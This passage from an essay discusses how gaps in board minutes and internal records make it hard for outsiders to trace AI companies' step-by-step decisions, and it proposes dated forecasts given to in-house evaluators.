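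Even board minutes may omit the decision that matters. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT came out, said in 2024 that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. The full minutes for November 2022 might therefore contain no discussion of the launch, though it was the company's most important step in widening access to its models.

A legislature leaves a much better record than a company, where a chief executive may change their mind without an earlier vote to compare with the later one. If a city council voted twice on street cameras, a historian could usually find the text of both proposals and each member's votes. They could then list the members who opposed full surveillance at first and supported it once the cameras were up. If several of those members had objected to the price in the first debate and spoke of wasted equipment in the second, that would be good evidence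 of a cost-lowering slope.

The public record has gaps as well. Politicians make deals in private and don't always give their real reasons, and the US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. Volokh gave up on case studies even though he was writing about laws and court rulings, which are far better documented than what AI companies do. Outsiders can compare a company's release dates and test results, and see what happens when a government or court intervenes, but they usually depend on the company, a leak or a lawsuit to learn the reasons for a decision.

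The gap is widest for steps toward greater AI autonomy inside a company. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it, and nobody outside could have compared that step with similar ones at other companies. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing.

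The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could examine some of the missing evidence, if their access covers records of release decisions. Before taking step A, a company could also give the evaluators a dated forecast of how likely it thinks step B is, when it expects to take it and what would change its mind. They could then compare the forecast with what the company did and with the reasons in its review records, without publishing its product plans.
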